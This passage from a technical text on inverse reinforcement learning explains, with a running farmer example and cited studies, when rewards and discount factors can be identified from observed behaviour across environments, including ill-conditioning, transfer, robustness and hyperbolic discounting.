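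The field example has four states. If we enter each forced move as two identical actions, the discount factors 0.5 and 0.9 give a rank of 5, but identification requires 7. Adding a third discount factor, 0.7, raises the rank to 10 and the requirement to 11. The rewards are still ambiguous because the farmer never returns to Field, so we can raise the wage and the rewards of planting together without changing the farmer's behaviour. Knowing the wage removes this ambiguity.

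The condition is simpler when only the discount factor changes. The equation for w and w̃ then becomes

w(s) − w̃(s) = Σ p(s'|s,a) [γw(s') − γ̃w̃(s')].

The left side does not depend on the action, so the function in brackets must have the same expected value at the next step whichever action the expert takes. If only constant functions have this property, the reward is identifiable up to a constant. The previous section gave the same condition for identifying a state-only reward from one expert. A second known discount factor can therefore replace the assumption that the reward is state-only, but it does not help where that assumption would not have identified the reward. Growing is such a case, because the farmer has no choice there.

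Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 for every pair. They also tested a grid of 100 cells in which moves sometimes went astray and the reward depended on both the cell and the direction of movement. Two experts whose moves went astray at different rates (settings of 0.2 and 0.4) were enough to recover this reward up to a constant. Two experts with the same rate but different discount factors were also enough.

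Random environments are easy cases because each action leads to a different distribution over next states. An environment with forced waiting gives far fewer independent equations, and waiting is common when actions have delayed effects.

### When small errors become large

Passing the rank test means that exact policies would determine the reward, but an observer has only estimates. In the field example, the harvest's reward works out as

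h = 12.5 × (y₀.₅ − 2y₀.₇ + y₀.₉),

where y is the log-odds of planting at each discount factor. If the observer overestimates the outer two by 0.1 and underestimates the middle one by 0.1, the errors add up to 0.4 and shift h by 5. The estimates are then 15 for the harvest, −7 for Growing and 2.35 for planting. A farmer who cares only about the harvest now seems to enjoy planting and to hate watching the crop grow. With all the errors reversed, the farmer seems to love a green field and dislike planting.

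Errors of this size are likely even in a large study. The farmer with γ = 0.5 plants only about once in 180 decisions, so an observer would need roughly 18,000 decisions to estimate the log-odds of planting with a standard error of 0.1. The observer would need about 1,850 decisions for the farmer with γ = 0.7 and 420 for the farmer with γ = 0.9. Even with that much data, the standard error of h is about 3, and reducing it to 1 would take more than nine times as much.

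Mathematicians call such equations *ill-conditioned*. The three equations are independent but nearly dependent, because γ² is close to a straight-line function of γ over this range of discount factors. Cao and colleagues recommend measuring this with the system's singular values, which describe how much the results of the equations change when the unknowns change in different directions. They divide the largest singular value by the second smallest, since the smallest is always zero when the reward has a free constant. Here the wage and the end state's reward fix the constant, so we divide by the smallest, which gives a ratio of about 127.

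Spreading out the discount factors makes the estimate of h less sensitive to measurement errors. With factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, errors of 0.1 in the log-odds can shift the estimate by at most 1.25. But a farmer with γ = 0.1 plants only about once in 2,000 decisions, so the log-odds take far longer to measure.

Changing the dynamics works better in this example. Keep γ at 0.9 and watch the farmer choose about three kinds of field: a safe one, one where hail destroys half of all plantings on the first day, and one where frost destroys half of the crops just before harvest. The farmer must know which is which. The value of planting is then

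- safe field: p + 0.9g + 0.81h = 8.1
- hail: p + 0.45g + 0.405h = 4.05
- frost: p + 0.9g + 0.405h = 4.05

Subtracting the third equation from the first gives h = 10, and errors of 0.1 now shift it by only about 0.5. The ratio of singular values falls to about 10. Frost is informative because it affects the harvest but nothing before it.

Uncertainty about the environment causes a similar problem, because a tiny error in a transition table can raise a matrix's rank and make an unidentifiable reward look identifiable. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin. If each estimated table is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, the true environments pass the test whenever the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. The number of samples needed for a given ε grows as 1/ε².

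More data would not correct a wrong assumption that the experts share a reward. Suppose the farmer with γ = 0.9 also enjoys planting a little, with a reward of 0.4, while the other two farmers are indifferent to it. An observer who assumes that all three share a reward will conclude that the harvest is worth 15. Three equations for three unknowns always have a solution here, so the observer could not detect the mistake from the data. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one person under changing conditions, which avoids this problem but requires that the person's preferences stay fixed and that their behaviour adapts to each change.

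### What the expert cannot influence

Some features of a reward stay hidden no matter how many environments the observer studies. Suppose rain makes the farmer miserable, lowering the reward by 2 in every state, including the end. The farmer cannot affect the weather, so rain lowers every plan's expected reward by the same amount and doesn't change which plan is best. The same is true in a wetter region, where the loss is larger.

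Rolland and colleagues prove that we can add a separate constant to the reward for each value of an *exogenous* variable without changing the expert's behaviour in any environment. An exogenous variable is a part of the state whose next value depends only on its current value, not on the expert's actions or the rest of the state. The result holds even if the variable affects everything else, as weather affects crops, and even if its transition probabilities differ between environments. Market prices, customer demand and economic shocks are often modelled as exogenous, so the result covers many applications in economics.

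Rolland and colleagues demonstrate this with a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest. The state combines the firm's capital with a productivity shock that the firm cannot influence, each with 20 possible levels. Two environments with different amounts of randomness in productivity gave a rank of 552, well short of the required 799. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three accounting quantities: sales, capital left after depreciation, and investment. This made the reward exactly identifiable, with weights of 1, 1 and −1. Investment costs the firm money today and brings in sales later, so here the assumption about features separates an immediate cost from a delayed benefit. The separation is only as reliable as the assumption that the firm's reward depends on these three quantities alone.

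### Choosing the environments

An experimenter who can design the environments may not need many. Amin and Singh show this for an expert who always acts optimally and a reward that depends only on the state. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that lies on the way. Adding walls can show which is true. The agent heads for y instead once x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four steps away. This reveals that y is rewarding and that its reward is at least a certain fraction of x's.

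If the experimenter can set the transition probabilities freely, they can find the whole reward with a series of binary searches. The experimenter first pairs the states. In each state, one action keeps the expert there and another moves them to the partner state, so the expert's choices show which of the two is at least as good. One environment can contain all the pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state.

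The experimenter then compares every other state s with these two by giving the expert a choice of two actions. One keeps the expert in s forever. The other leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise, and the expert then stays there forever. If the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, an expert who is indifferent between the two actions must value s at 1 − α. The experimenter searches for every state's α at the same time.

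The number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error on a scale from 0 to 1. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough. If the expert always acts optimally, the scale of the rewards remains unknown.

Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic. Nobody could keep a farmer at harvest time forever, for example. They therefore also study an experimenter who must choose from a fixed collection of environments. Their greedy algorithm always picks the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in the volume of the feasible reward set, whatever the expert does. If the best possible strategy can guarantee to eliminate a volume M using n environments, the greedy algorithm eliminates at least M − ε using n ln(M/ε) environments. It therefore needs at most about 4.6 times as many environments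 as the best strategy to get within 1 per cent of M. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an experiment rules out less if earlier ones have already ruled out more.

Tests of the greedy algorithm used mazes of 100 squares, in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The largest error on any square averaged more than 5 for the best method that used a single maze. After 25 mazes, it averaged 0.27 for the greedy algorithm and 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The greedy algorithm needed 16 mazes to reach 0.97. These runs used an approximation that compared ten randomly drawn mazes in each round, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them.

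Volume is also an imperfect measure of what the observer has learned, because a feasible set can have almost no volume and still be long in one direction. For example, after watching the farmer at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the observer is left with a line of possible rewards. The line has zero volume, but h can take any value along it.

### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

An observer who only wants to predict behaviour may not need to remove all the ambiguity in the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits the experts in two environments will produce the right policy in a third if and only if every change of reward that is a shaping in both of the first two is also a shaping in the third. If this holds, watching an expert in the third environment would add no information about the reward. To check the condition, we test whether the rank for all three environments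 exceeds the rank for the first two by exactly |S|. If the condition fails, at least one reward that fits the old behaviour leads to a suboptimal policy in the new environment.

The field example illustrates this with the two farmers who behave identically at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The table gives the share of plantings for each farmer, with γ = 0.9 unless stated otherwise.

| New situation | Farmer who wants the harvest | Farmer who wants a green field |
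|---|---|---|
| Wage rises from 7.7 to 8.7 | 35% | 35% |
| γ = 0.7 | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Extra unrewarded step before harvest | 40% | 60% |
| Hail destroys half of all plantings on the first day | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Frost destroys half of the crops before harvest | 2.5% | 60% |

Only the first prediction is the same for both. Under the rank condition, the small disagreement at γ = 0.7 and the huge one over frost are both failures, but an observer could reasonably accept the small one. Whether a reward learned in one environment will work in another is therefore partly a matter of degree. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also studied this question in 2024.

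Rolland and colleagues prove that observing the expert under two discount factors is enough to predict its behaviour under any third if the environment has an action that *commutes* with every other, meaning that taking the two actions in either order gives the same probabilities for where the expert ends up. Moves on an open grid nearly satisfy this, because going up and then right leads to the same cell as going right and then up, except at the edges. In their grid, behaviour under two discount factors predicted behaviour under a third despite the edges. The condition fails in the farming example, because a farmer who has taken the wage can no longer plant.

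Rolland and colleagues also added wind to the grid, which pushed the agent one extra step in a random direction. The agent cannot influence the wind, so the reward is never fully identifiable. Each expert faced a different distribution of wind directions, and the ambiguity shrank with each expert up to the fourth, but no further. With four or more experts, the learned reward gave the right policy for other wind distributions. They suspect that the number four is related to the number of possible wind directions. Similarly, the two environments in the investment model did not identify the reward, but they were enough to predict the firm's behaviour in a third where productivity varied far more.

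These predictions work because the wind and the productivity shock remain outside the expert's control in the new environment. If the farmer who hates rain could move somewhere drier, the hidden part of the reward would affect that decision, and the old records would not help predict whether the farmer moves.

### Which changes are predictable from one environment?

Economists call predictions of this kind counterfactuals, and Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues have studied which of them are identified in dynamic discrete choice. For soft-optimal experts, several cases follow from Theorem 1. Suppose a policy-maker adds a known amount to some of the rewards, while the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. Any two rewards that explain the old behaviour differ only by potential shaping, and adding the same amount to both preserves that difference, so they predict the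 same new behaviour. For the same reason, the new behaviour is also identified when an option is removed from a state.

For example, a subsidy of 5 for each harvest adds 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 to the value of planting for every farmer who fits the old record, so the share of plantings rises to 98.8 per cent whatever the farmer's motive. The observer only has to know what the subsidy is worth on the scale where λ = 1.

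The observer cannot predict how the expert will respond to a proportional change in a reward without knowing how large the reward was to begin with. For example, a 50 per cent increase raises the value of a harvest from 10 to 15, which has the same effect as the subsidy, but it makes no difference if the harvest was worth nothing. Responses to changes in delays or risks are also unpredictable in general, as the longer season and the hail showed.

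The observer can also compare policies in the old environment without knowing the expert's reward, because the log-policy reward preserves the difference in value between any two policies. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves this and derives estimators with confidence intervals for these comparisons, including for an expert who adapts to having fewer options.

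### Carrying an estimated reward to a new environment

When the observer does need the reward itself, any error in estimating it carries over into the new environment. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to limit the effect of this error. They use demonstrations from an expert in a source environment and separate records of how actions affect states in a target environment. The target may have different dynamics, a different discount factor and a different noise level λ. They remove the ambiguity in the reward in advance by fixing its average in each state under a chosen policy, which generalises the anchor action of the previous section.

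The obvious method first estimates the reward from the source data, then treats that estimate as exact when working out a policy for the target. The source estimate never satisfies its own Bellman equation perfectly, and the second step treats the leftover error as part of the reward. Hao and colleagues propose solving the source and target equations together. They prove that small leftover errors in the source equation then have no first-order effect on the target values. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities still have a first-order effect under either method.

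The comparison used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight possible treatments, with "no treatment" as the anchor. It used 25,000 episodes from the target but only 2,500 from the source, because expert demonstrations are often scarce. At the lowest noise level, solving the equations together reduced the mean squared error in the target's state values from 83.4 to 6.7. But the loss from following the learned policy instead of the best one fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, so the method is most useful to someone who needs accurate values as well as a good policy.

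Neither method can correct a wrong anchor. If the analyst wrongly assumes that clinicians find "no treatment" equally acceptable for every patient, both methods will converge on the same wrong reward.

### Acting on a reward that remains ambiguous

An observer who can neither collect more data nor defend a further assumption can still choose cautiously. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing whatever has the smallest worst-case loss across the rewards in the set. The size of that loss shows how inadequate the data are for the task. It also measures how much harm an ambiguity can do, whereas Skalse and colleagues' test, described earlier, only detects whether it can do any.

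In the example of the crop that takes an extra step to ripen, suppose the observer knows that Growing has no reward and that the harvest is worth between 0 and 10. Records of the usual crop fix p + 0.81h at 8.1, so planting the slower crop is worth between 7.29 and 8.1. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, about 7.7, which is wrong by at most 0.41. An observer who picked an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by 0.81.

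Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates the difference in value between any two policies. It accepts demonstrations from several environments, each from an expert who is within a known distance of optimal, and comparisons between trajectories or policies. It searches the feasible set, the rewards consistent with all this data, for the largest and smallest possible difference and returns the midpoint, with half the range as the worst-case error. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the data and computing time it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided that some reward satisfies all the constraints by some margin.

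The demonstration involves a driver, Alice, on a road with three lanes and three kinds of object that she likes to different degrees. The algorithm had to estimate from six pieces of feedback how much Alice preferred always steering right to always steering left. The feasible differences ran from −0.62 to 1.02, so it returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. Because the range includes zero, the feedback was not enough to determine which policy Alice preferred, and choosing a reward arbitrarily would have hidden this.

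Cautious estimates depend heavily on the limits the observer places on the reward. If the harvest could be worth up to 20 instead of 10, the slower crop would be worth between 6.48 and 8.1. The estimate would fall to 7.29 and the worst-case error would double. The observer cannot learn these limits from behaviour in one environment.

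## Can the expert's patience be inferred together with the reward?

An observer who uses several discount factors to identify a reward has to know their values, but in practice these are usually guesses. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, report that researchers tend to fix the discount factor at a plausible value such as 0.95, although estimates vary a lot between populations and kinds of choice. A wrong guess distorts the inferred reward, since an expert may wait for something either out of patience or because they want it very much.

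### Patience or desire

We assume for now that planting and growing bring no reward of their own, so planting is worth γ²h, where h is the reward for the harvest. Every farmer with γ²h = 8.1 plants 60 per cent of the time, but these farmers respond very differently to a variety that needs an extra step to ripen.

| γ | Harvest reward h | Share of plantings | Share with an extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
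| 0.99 | 8.26 | 60% | 58% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 32.4 | 60% | 2.5% |
| 0.3 | 90 | 60% | 0.5% |

A patient farmer who values the harvest modestly can behave just like an impatient farmer who values it highly. This means we cannot reliably predict the effect of the earlier subsidy without knowing γ. The subsidy of 5 per harvest adds 5γ² to the value of planting, so if γ = 0.5, it would raise the share of plantings to only 84 per cent, instead of 98.8.

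### Any discount factor can fit

Knowing the rewards of anchor actions is not enough to infer the expert's patience. Magnac and Thesmar also showed that the anchor calculation works with any γ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Each γ gives one set of rewards, and every such set reproduces the expert's choices exactly.

Take the version of the field example in which a dealer buys the young or the ripe crop. Selling the crop or taking the wage ends the process, so the state values we found earlier do not depend on γ. The rewards for planting and waiting do:

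| Assumed γ | Planting | Waiting | Harvesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.90 | 4.19 | 10 |
| 0 | 8.78 | 9.43 | 10 |

All three rows fit the same records perfectly. In the last row, the farmer ignores the future and apparently enjoys waiting almost as much as harvesting. Underestimating patience therefore moves inferred reward from the delayed effect to the actions that lead to it. Rawat and Rust conclude that we can identify the discount factor only by restricting the rewards.

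### Changing the future but not the present

The most common restriction is that some variable changes the future consequences of an action but not its immediate reward. The expert's response to that variable then shows how much they care about the future. Economists call this an *exclusion restriction*, because it excludes the variable from the immediate reward.

The ripening time of a crop could be such a variable. Suppose that planting feels the same whichever variety the farmer sows, and that the observer knows that growing brings no reward and a harvest is worth 10. The observer does not know γ or the reward for planting. The farmer plants the usual variety with log-odds of 0.4 and the slower one with log-odds of −0.41. Subtracting removes both the planting reward and the wage:

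10γ² − 10γ³ = 0.81.

The two solutions are γ = 0.9, which describes a patient farmer, and γ = 0.354, which describes an impatient farmer who gets a reward of 6.85 from planting itself. An extra step of waiting lowers the value of planting only a little for either farmer, because the patient one discounts the delay only slightly and the impatient one already placed little value on the harvest. A variety that needs yet another step would distinguish them, since the patient farmer would plant it 24 per cent of the time and the impatient one 33 per cent.

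Abbring and Daljord show that this can happen in general. Suppose that the anchor's reward is zero everywhere and that some other action a has the same reward in two states, x and y. For λ = 1, the log-odds of a against the anchor equal a's reward plus γ times the difference in expected next value between the two actions. Subtracting the log-odds in y from those in x leaves

log-odds in x − log-odds in y = γD(I − γP₀)⁻¹m.

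P₀ is the transition table for the anchor action a₀, and m lists −log π(a₀|s) for every state s. D is the row of differences between a's and a₀'s transition probabilities in state x, minus the same differences in state y. The term (I − γP₀)⁻¹m is the value function from the anchor calculation. Only γ is unknown, but it appears twice, so the equation may have more than one solution. In Abbring and Daljord's example with two actions and three states, γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 both fit.

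They prove that if the log-odds in x and y differ, then for any bound below 1, only finitely many discount factors under that bound can fit. Using several exclusion restrictions can narrow the set further, because the true discount factor γ must satisfy them all.

The solution is unique in many stopping and renewal problems. Replacing a bus engine resets the mileage to zero whatever it was before, so all the rows of P₀ are the same. Since the entries of D sum to zero, DP₀ is zero and the right side reduces to γDm. The observer can then divide by Dm to find γ, as long as Dm is not zero. But the calculation assumes that running a bus brings the same immediate reward at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord consider questionable for Rust's buses.

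Magnac and Thesmar's exclusion restriction also gives a unique answer. It requires two states to have the same "current value", which is the difference in value between taking a now and taking the anchor now, when the anchor follows at the next step in both cases. The current value includes future rewards as well as immediate ones, so it is hard to judge whether the restriction holds. Abbring and Daljord point out that applied papers often cite the theorem as if it concerned only immediate rewards.

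### Where such variables come from

In American prescription drug insurance, one candidate exclusion restriction is that a given drug does a patient the same amount of good regardless of their past spending. Finkelstein and colleagues studied data in which patients paid 25 per cent of further costs once their yearly spending passed $275, and the full cost once it passed $2,510. A patient who ignores the future changes their behaviour only on reaching the higher threshold, whereas one who looks ahead cuts back earlier if they expect to cross it before the year ends.

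Rossi used a petrol company's reward scheme in a similar way. Customers bought petrol more often as they approached the points needed for a prize, as we would expect if they discounted a distant prize more than a near one. This is evidence of discounting only if the points do not affect how much customers enjoy buying petrol, because a customer who enjoys watching the total climb could show the same pattern.

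Time can be the excluded variable if rewards stay constant as a known end approaches. Suppose the farmer's lease is ending and the dealer still buys crops. With one step left, the farmer has no time to harvest a young crop, so he nearly always sells it and waits only about once in 4,900 decisions. With two steps left, he waits 72 per cent of the time. The log-odds of waiting over selling are 9.43 higher with two steps left, and this difference must equal γ times the value of having a ripe crop. The dealer's price and the share of ripe crops sold give that value as 10.47, so γ = 9.43/10.47 = 0.9.

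Without the dealer, we can infer from the lease that the harvest contributes γ²h = 8.1 to the value of planting, but not how much of this is due to patience.

An exclusion restriction can also be wrong without the observer noticing. If the unpleasantness of sowing the slower variety lowers its reward by 0.3, the difference in log-odds becomes 1.11. Discount factors of about 0.84 and 0.45 then both fit perfectly, but neither is right. The observer might detect a larger violation, because 10γ²(1 − γ) cannot exceed 1.48 for any γ. Abbring and Daljord stress that exclusion restrictions can be tested in this way, whereas the unrestricted model fits any set of choices.

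Small errors can also change the estimates a lot. If the observer does not know what the harvest is worth, three varieties with ripening times of two, three and four steps are enough to identify γ. The log-odds fall by 0.81 and then by 0.729, and the ratio of the second fall to the first gives γ = 0.9. But errors of 0.1 in each of the log-odds could put the estimate anywhere from 0.52 to well above 1.

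### Experts whose preferences change with time

A single discount factor may not describe patience correctly. Under exponential discounting, a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. Many experiments suggest that people and other animals discount hyperbolically, so that the reward has weight 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means less patience. This weight falls steeply at first and then levels off.

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study what an observer can infer about experts who discount non-exponentially. They recall a theorem going back to Strotz (1955) that only exponential discounting keeps preferences consistent over time. Under any other kind, a person may prefer one plan today and a different one later, merely because time has passed.

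In their example, a person can buy a gym membership, with a reward of −1, or go home. A member can then exercise, with a reward of −16, or go home. Exercise brings a reward of 30 one step later, and going home brings nothing. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1, ½, ⅓ and so on.

Before buying, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. After buying, exercise is immediate and is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would now prefer to go home. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of expert who deal with this conflict differently:

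- A *resolute* expert keeps to the plan that was best at the start, so they buy the membership and exercise.
- A *naive* expert makes the best plan from each state but does not foresee the change of mind. They buy the membership and then go home.
- A *sophisticated* expert foresees what they will do later. They know they would not exercise, so they never buy the membership.

With exponential discounting, all three behave optimally and the distinction disappears.

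To make the behaviour informative, Skalse and Abate add softmax noise to each expert's choices, computing Q as if later choices were free of noise. They prove that the policy of a naive or a sophisticated expert determines the reward up to a generalised form of potential shaping. Two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when their action values, computed for that kind of expert, differ only by a function of the state. Ordinary shaping has a simple formula, but finding the equivalent rewards here generally requires working backwards from the end of the episode. The resolute expert's choices depend on the time as well as the state, and Skalse and Abate leave open exactly what those choices identify about the reward.

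### Why the wrong discounting matters

A second reward for the gym gives 1 for buying a membership, −1 for exercising and 0 for the later benefit. Under either reward, a naive person with λ = 1 buys a membership 73 per cent of the time and, once a member, exercises 27 per cent of the time. These rates therefore can't show whether the person wants to be fit but fails to follow through, as under the first reward, or likes owning a membership and gets nothing out of exercise, as under the second.

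An assistant that plans for this person with exponential discounting and γ = 0.9 would recommend joining and exercising (worth 8.9) under the original reward, but joining and going home under the second. We also cannot tell from the records that the person discounts hyperbolically, because the second reward fits them equally well under exponential discounting with any γ.

Theorems 8 and 9 in Skalse and Abate's paper generalise this problem. They concern an observer who learns a reward from an expert with one discount function, then uses that reward to predict or plan with a different discount function. Both theorems cover all three kinds of expert and any amount of softmax noise.

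Theorem 8 applies whenever the two discount functions differ at some delay that could occur in an environment with the given number of states. There is then an environment in which every reward has a counterpart that produces the same observed behaviour but different behaviour under the other discount function. An observer who knew the expert's policy perfectly still could not tell which of the two rewards is right.

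When the discount functions differ over the first step, the problem also arises in ordinary environments. Theorem 9 shows that every reward then has such a counterpart in any environment that always ends within a fixed number of steps and in which the expert's choice affects the probability of reaching at least one non-terminal state. Both theorems also show that the two rewards can have different optimal policies under exponential discounting.

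The field example meets the conditions of Theorem 9, even though its discounting is exponential. The farmer who enjoys planting and the farmer who wants the harvest behave alike at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.5 planting is worth 8.1 to the first and 2.5 to the second.

In the gym example, hyperbolic discounting and exponential discounting with γ = 0.5 both halve a reward after one step, so Theorem 9 does not cover this pair. The problem still occurs because their weights differ after two steps (⅓ against ¼). With γ = 0.5, going straight home is best under the original reward, but buying a membership is best under the second reward.

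These theorems show that a misleading reward always exists, not that an algorithm will choose it or that the resulting mistake will be serious. An observer who can narrow the set of possible rewards, perhaps because they know that nobody enjoys paying for a gym, may be able to rule out the misleading one.

### Measuring present bias

Economists often replace hyperbolic discounting with a simpler version called *quasi-hyperbolic* discounting. Rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps away have weights 1, βδ, βδ² and βδ³. The number δ is an ordinary discount factor, and a β below 1 reduces the weight of every later reward. In the original field example, β cannot be separated from the size of the harvest, because the harvest is never immediate when the farmer decides whether to plant.

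*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) extends the earlier results to sophisticated experts of this kind. With known anchors, exactly one reward again fits each pair of β and δ. Identifying both parameters takes at least two exclusion restrictions, and even then several pairs may fit.

In a problem with a known end, the observer also needs at least three periods. With one period left after the current one, the expert weights the future only by βδ, so choices made then can reveal this product but not β and δ separately. A choice made one period earlier involves a reward two periods away and can separate them. In Abbring and colleagues' simulations, however, the estimates of βδ are precise but those of β and δ are poor, because the two parameters affect choices in nearly interchangeable ways.

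They suggest looking directly for changes of mind instead. In an example from Thaler, people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. People who foresee such reversals may pay to restrict their own future choices. The sophisticated person in the gym example would pay almost 1 for a contract that forced them to exercise, because the full plan is worth 1 to them at the start. A naive person would see no need for the contract. Abbring and colleagues know of no study that has formally used this willingness to pay to identify a dynamic discrete choice model.

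### Choosing a short horizon deliberately

An observer who only wants to imitate the expert may do better by assuming a discount factor γ lower than the expert's. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) argue that this helps avoid overfitting, where a model fits the accidents of a small sample and then fails on other data. A low γ makes the algorithm look only a few steps ahead, which they argue leaves it fewer policies to choose from.

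They bound the value lost by following the learned policy instead of the expert's. Let γ₀ be the expert's discount factor, γ the one used for learning, N the number of demonstrated state-action pairs and R_max the largest possible reward. With probability at least 1 − q, the loss is at most

2R_max/(1 − γ)² × √(log(|S||Π_γ|/q)/(2N)) + (γ₀ − γ)R_max/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)).

Π_γ is the set of policies that can be optimal under the candidate rewards. The first term comes from having few demonstrations and grows with γ. The second comes from planning over too short a horizon and disappears when γ = γ₀. An intermediate γ may therefore be best.

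The bound is too loose to identify that value. With γ₀ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100R_max. For 100 states, 100 demonstrated pairs and q = 0.05, the bound never drops below 99R_max, even if we count only one policy in Π_γ.

Whether Π_γ grows with γ depends on which rewards are allowed. Xu and colleagues prove that it contains one policy at γ = 0 and nearly all policies as γ approaches 1. The set can start with a single policy only if all the candidate rewards agree on which action is best immediately. If the reward can be any function of state and action, any policy can be made optimal at every γ by a reward of 1 for its actions and 0 for all others.

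The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues used two kinds of grid world, one with a few rewarded goals and one with rewards that depended on nearby objects. They ran four tasks, each in ten random environments, with an expert whose discount factor was 0.99. They modified Ng and Russell's linear programme and a maximum-entropy method to work with other horizons, then counted the states where the learned policy and the expert chose different actions.

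In all four tasks, and for every amount of data, the best discount factor γ was below 0.99. With limited data, the errors typically fell as γ increased, then rose sharply. With very few demonstrations, the best γ was relatively high, because a high γ helped the algorithm extrapolate to states it had not seen. As the amount of data increased, the best γ fell sharply, then gradually rose again.

An observer who does not know the best discount factor γ can choose one by cross-validation. Xu and colleagues set aside 20 per cent of the demonstrations, learned a reward from the rest with each of 20 randomly drawn values of γ, and kept the value that gave the fewest errors on the held-out part. The resulting policies were almost as good as those chosen with access to the expert's action in every state, and better than those learned with the true discount factor.

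### What happens to late rewards

Cross-validation selects the γ that best predicts behaviour in the same environment, so the selected γ does not measure the expert's patience. In these experiments, it would have understated the patience of a patient expert.

A short horizon also inflates our estimates of late rewards. If we learn from the farmer with γ = 0.5 and assume that only the harvest brings a reward, the harvest must be worth 32.4 to explain the planting. In general, the estimate for a reward k steps away grows by a factor of (γ₀/γ)ᵏ. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 multiplies the estimate by 2.6 for a reward 10 steps away, and by about 14,000 for one 100 steps away.

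Most methods limit how large a reward can be, so they must move reward to earlier actions instead of increasing the reward for the harvest. If no reward may exceed 10, a harvest adds at most 2.5 to the value of planting at γ = 0.5, so planting must have a reward of at least 5.6. If the algorithm looks only one step ahead, its lookahead from Field doesn't reach the harvest, and it must attribute the whole 8.1 to planting and growing.

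These distortions need not harm imitation if the learned reward is used with the γ that produced it. If the learned harvest reward of 32.4 were used with the farmer's true γ of 0.9, planting would be worth 26.2 and the model would predict that the farmer almost never takes the wage. Even with the γ that produced the reward, the model would predict that an extra step of ripening cuts planting to 2.5 per cent, when the farmer would actually plant 40 per cent of the time. So a short horizon can be sensible for copying behaviour from a small sample, but it is a poor choice for finding out whether the expert values a delayed effect.

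### Several experts with different patience

Experts may have the same reward but differ in how long they will wait for it. Observing several of them can help infer that reward when their discount factors are unknown, but only in environments with enough variety.

The field example is too simple for an observer to identify discount factors. Suppose three farmers care only about a harvest worth 10 and have discount factors of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They would behave the same way if every discount factor were halved and the harvest were worth 40. Adding more farmers doesn't help, because each adds one equation and one unknown. The observer can find only the ratios between the discount factors, which are enough to rank the farmers by patience.

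*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies richer environments in which all the experts share a reward that depends only on the state. For any proposed set of discount factors, the softmax equations form a linear system whose unknowns are the shared reward and each expert's values. With K experts there are K|A||S| equations and (K + 1)|S| unknowns, so the system will often have no solution if the discount factors are wrong. A version of Rolland and colleagues' rank test shows whether a solution exists.

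They applied the test to three small environments, trying discount factors at intervals of 0.01. With three experts, a shared reward fitted only at the true discount factors. With two experts in the simplest environment, every pair of discount factors they tried fitted, each with its own reward, so a perfect fit did not show that the discount factors were right. About 40 per cent of these rewards led to poor policies on new tasks. Rawat and Rust cite this work as showing that experts with different horizons identify both rewards and discount factors. However, the evidence is a search over three examples, not a general theorem.

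Testing every combination of discount factors soon becomes impractical, so Yao and colleagues developed two algorithms that search for promising ones and solve for the reward at each step. The first is for experts who always act optimally. It maximises the smallest advantage of an expert's action over the alternatives, in states where the experts can be told apart, because adding up the objectives of the linear programme can give several experts the same discount factor, which would mean that they had no reason to behave differently. The second is for soft-optimal experts and matches each expert's feature expectations. Maximising the usual discounted likelihood over rewards and discount factors does not always reproduce the experts' policies, even with unlimited data.

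The learned rewards mostly worked well on similar new tasks, but the learned discount factors were less reliable estimates. In one environment, the linear programme returned discount factors of roughly 0, 0.35 and 1, which ranked the experts correctly but did not match their true discount factors.

Yao and colleagues suggest that clinicians who take patients off ventilators sooner may have shorter planning horizons. But they might also worry more about the harm that ventilation causes. A method that assumes all clinicians share the same reward can only attribute the difference to impatience.

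## What if the recorded state does not show the delay?

The theorems in the earlier sections assume that the recorded state includes everything from the past that affects the expert's later rewards and choices. In the field example, the state Growing shows that the farmer has planted. If a record leaves out something relevant, the observer can enlarge the state to include it, and the theorems apply again. But this creates more states, and by Theorem 1 each one has a value that the observer doesn't know.

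### Rewards that depend on the past

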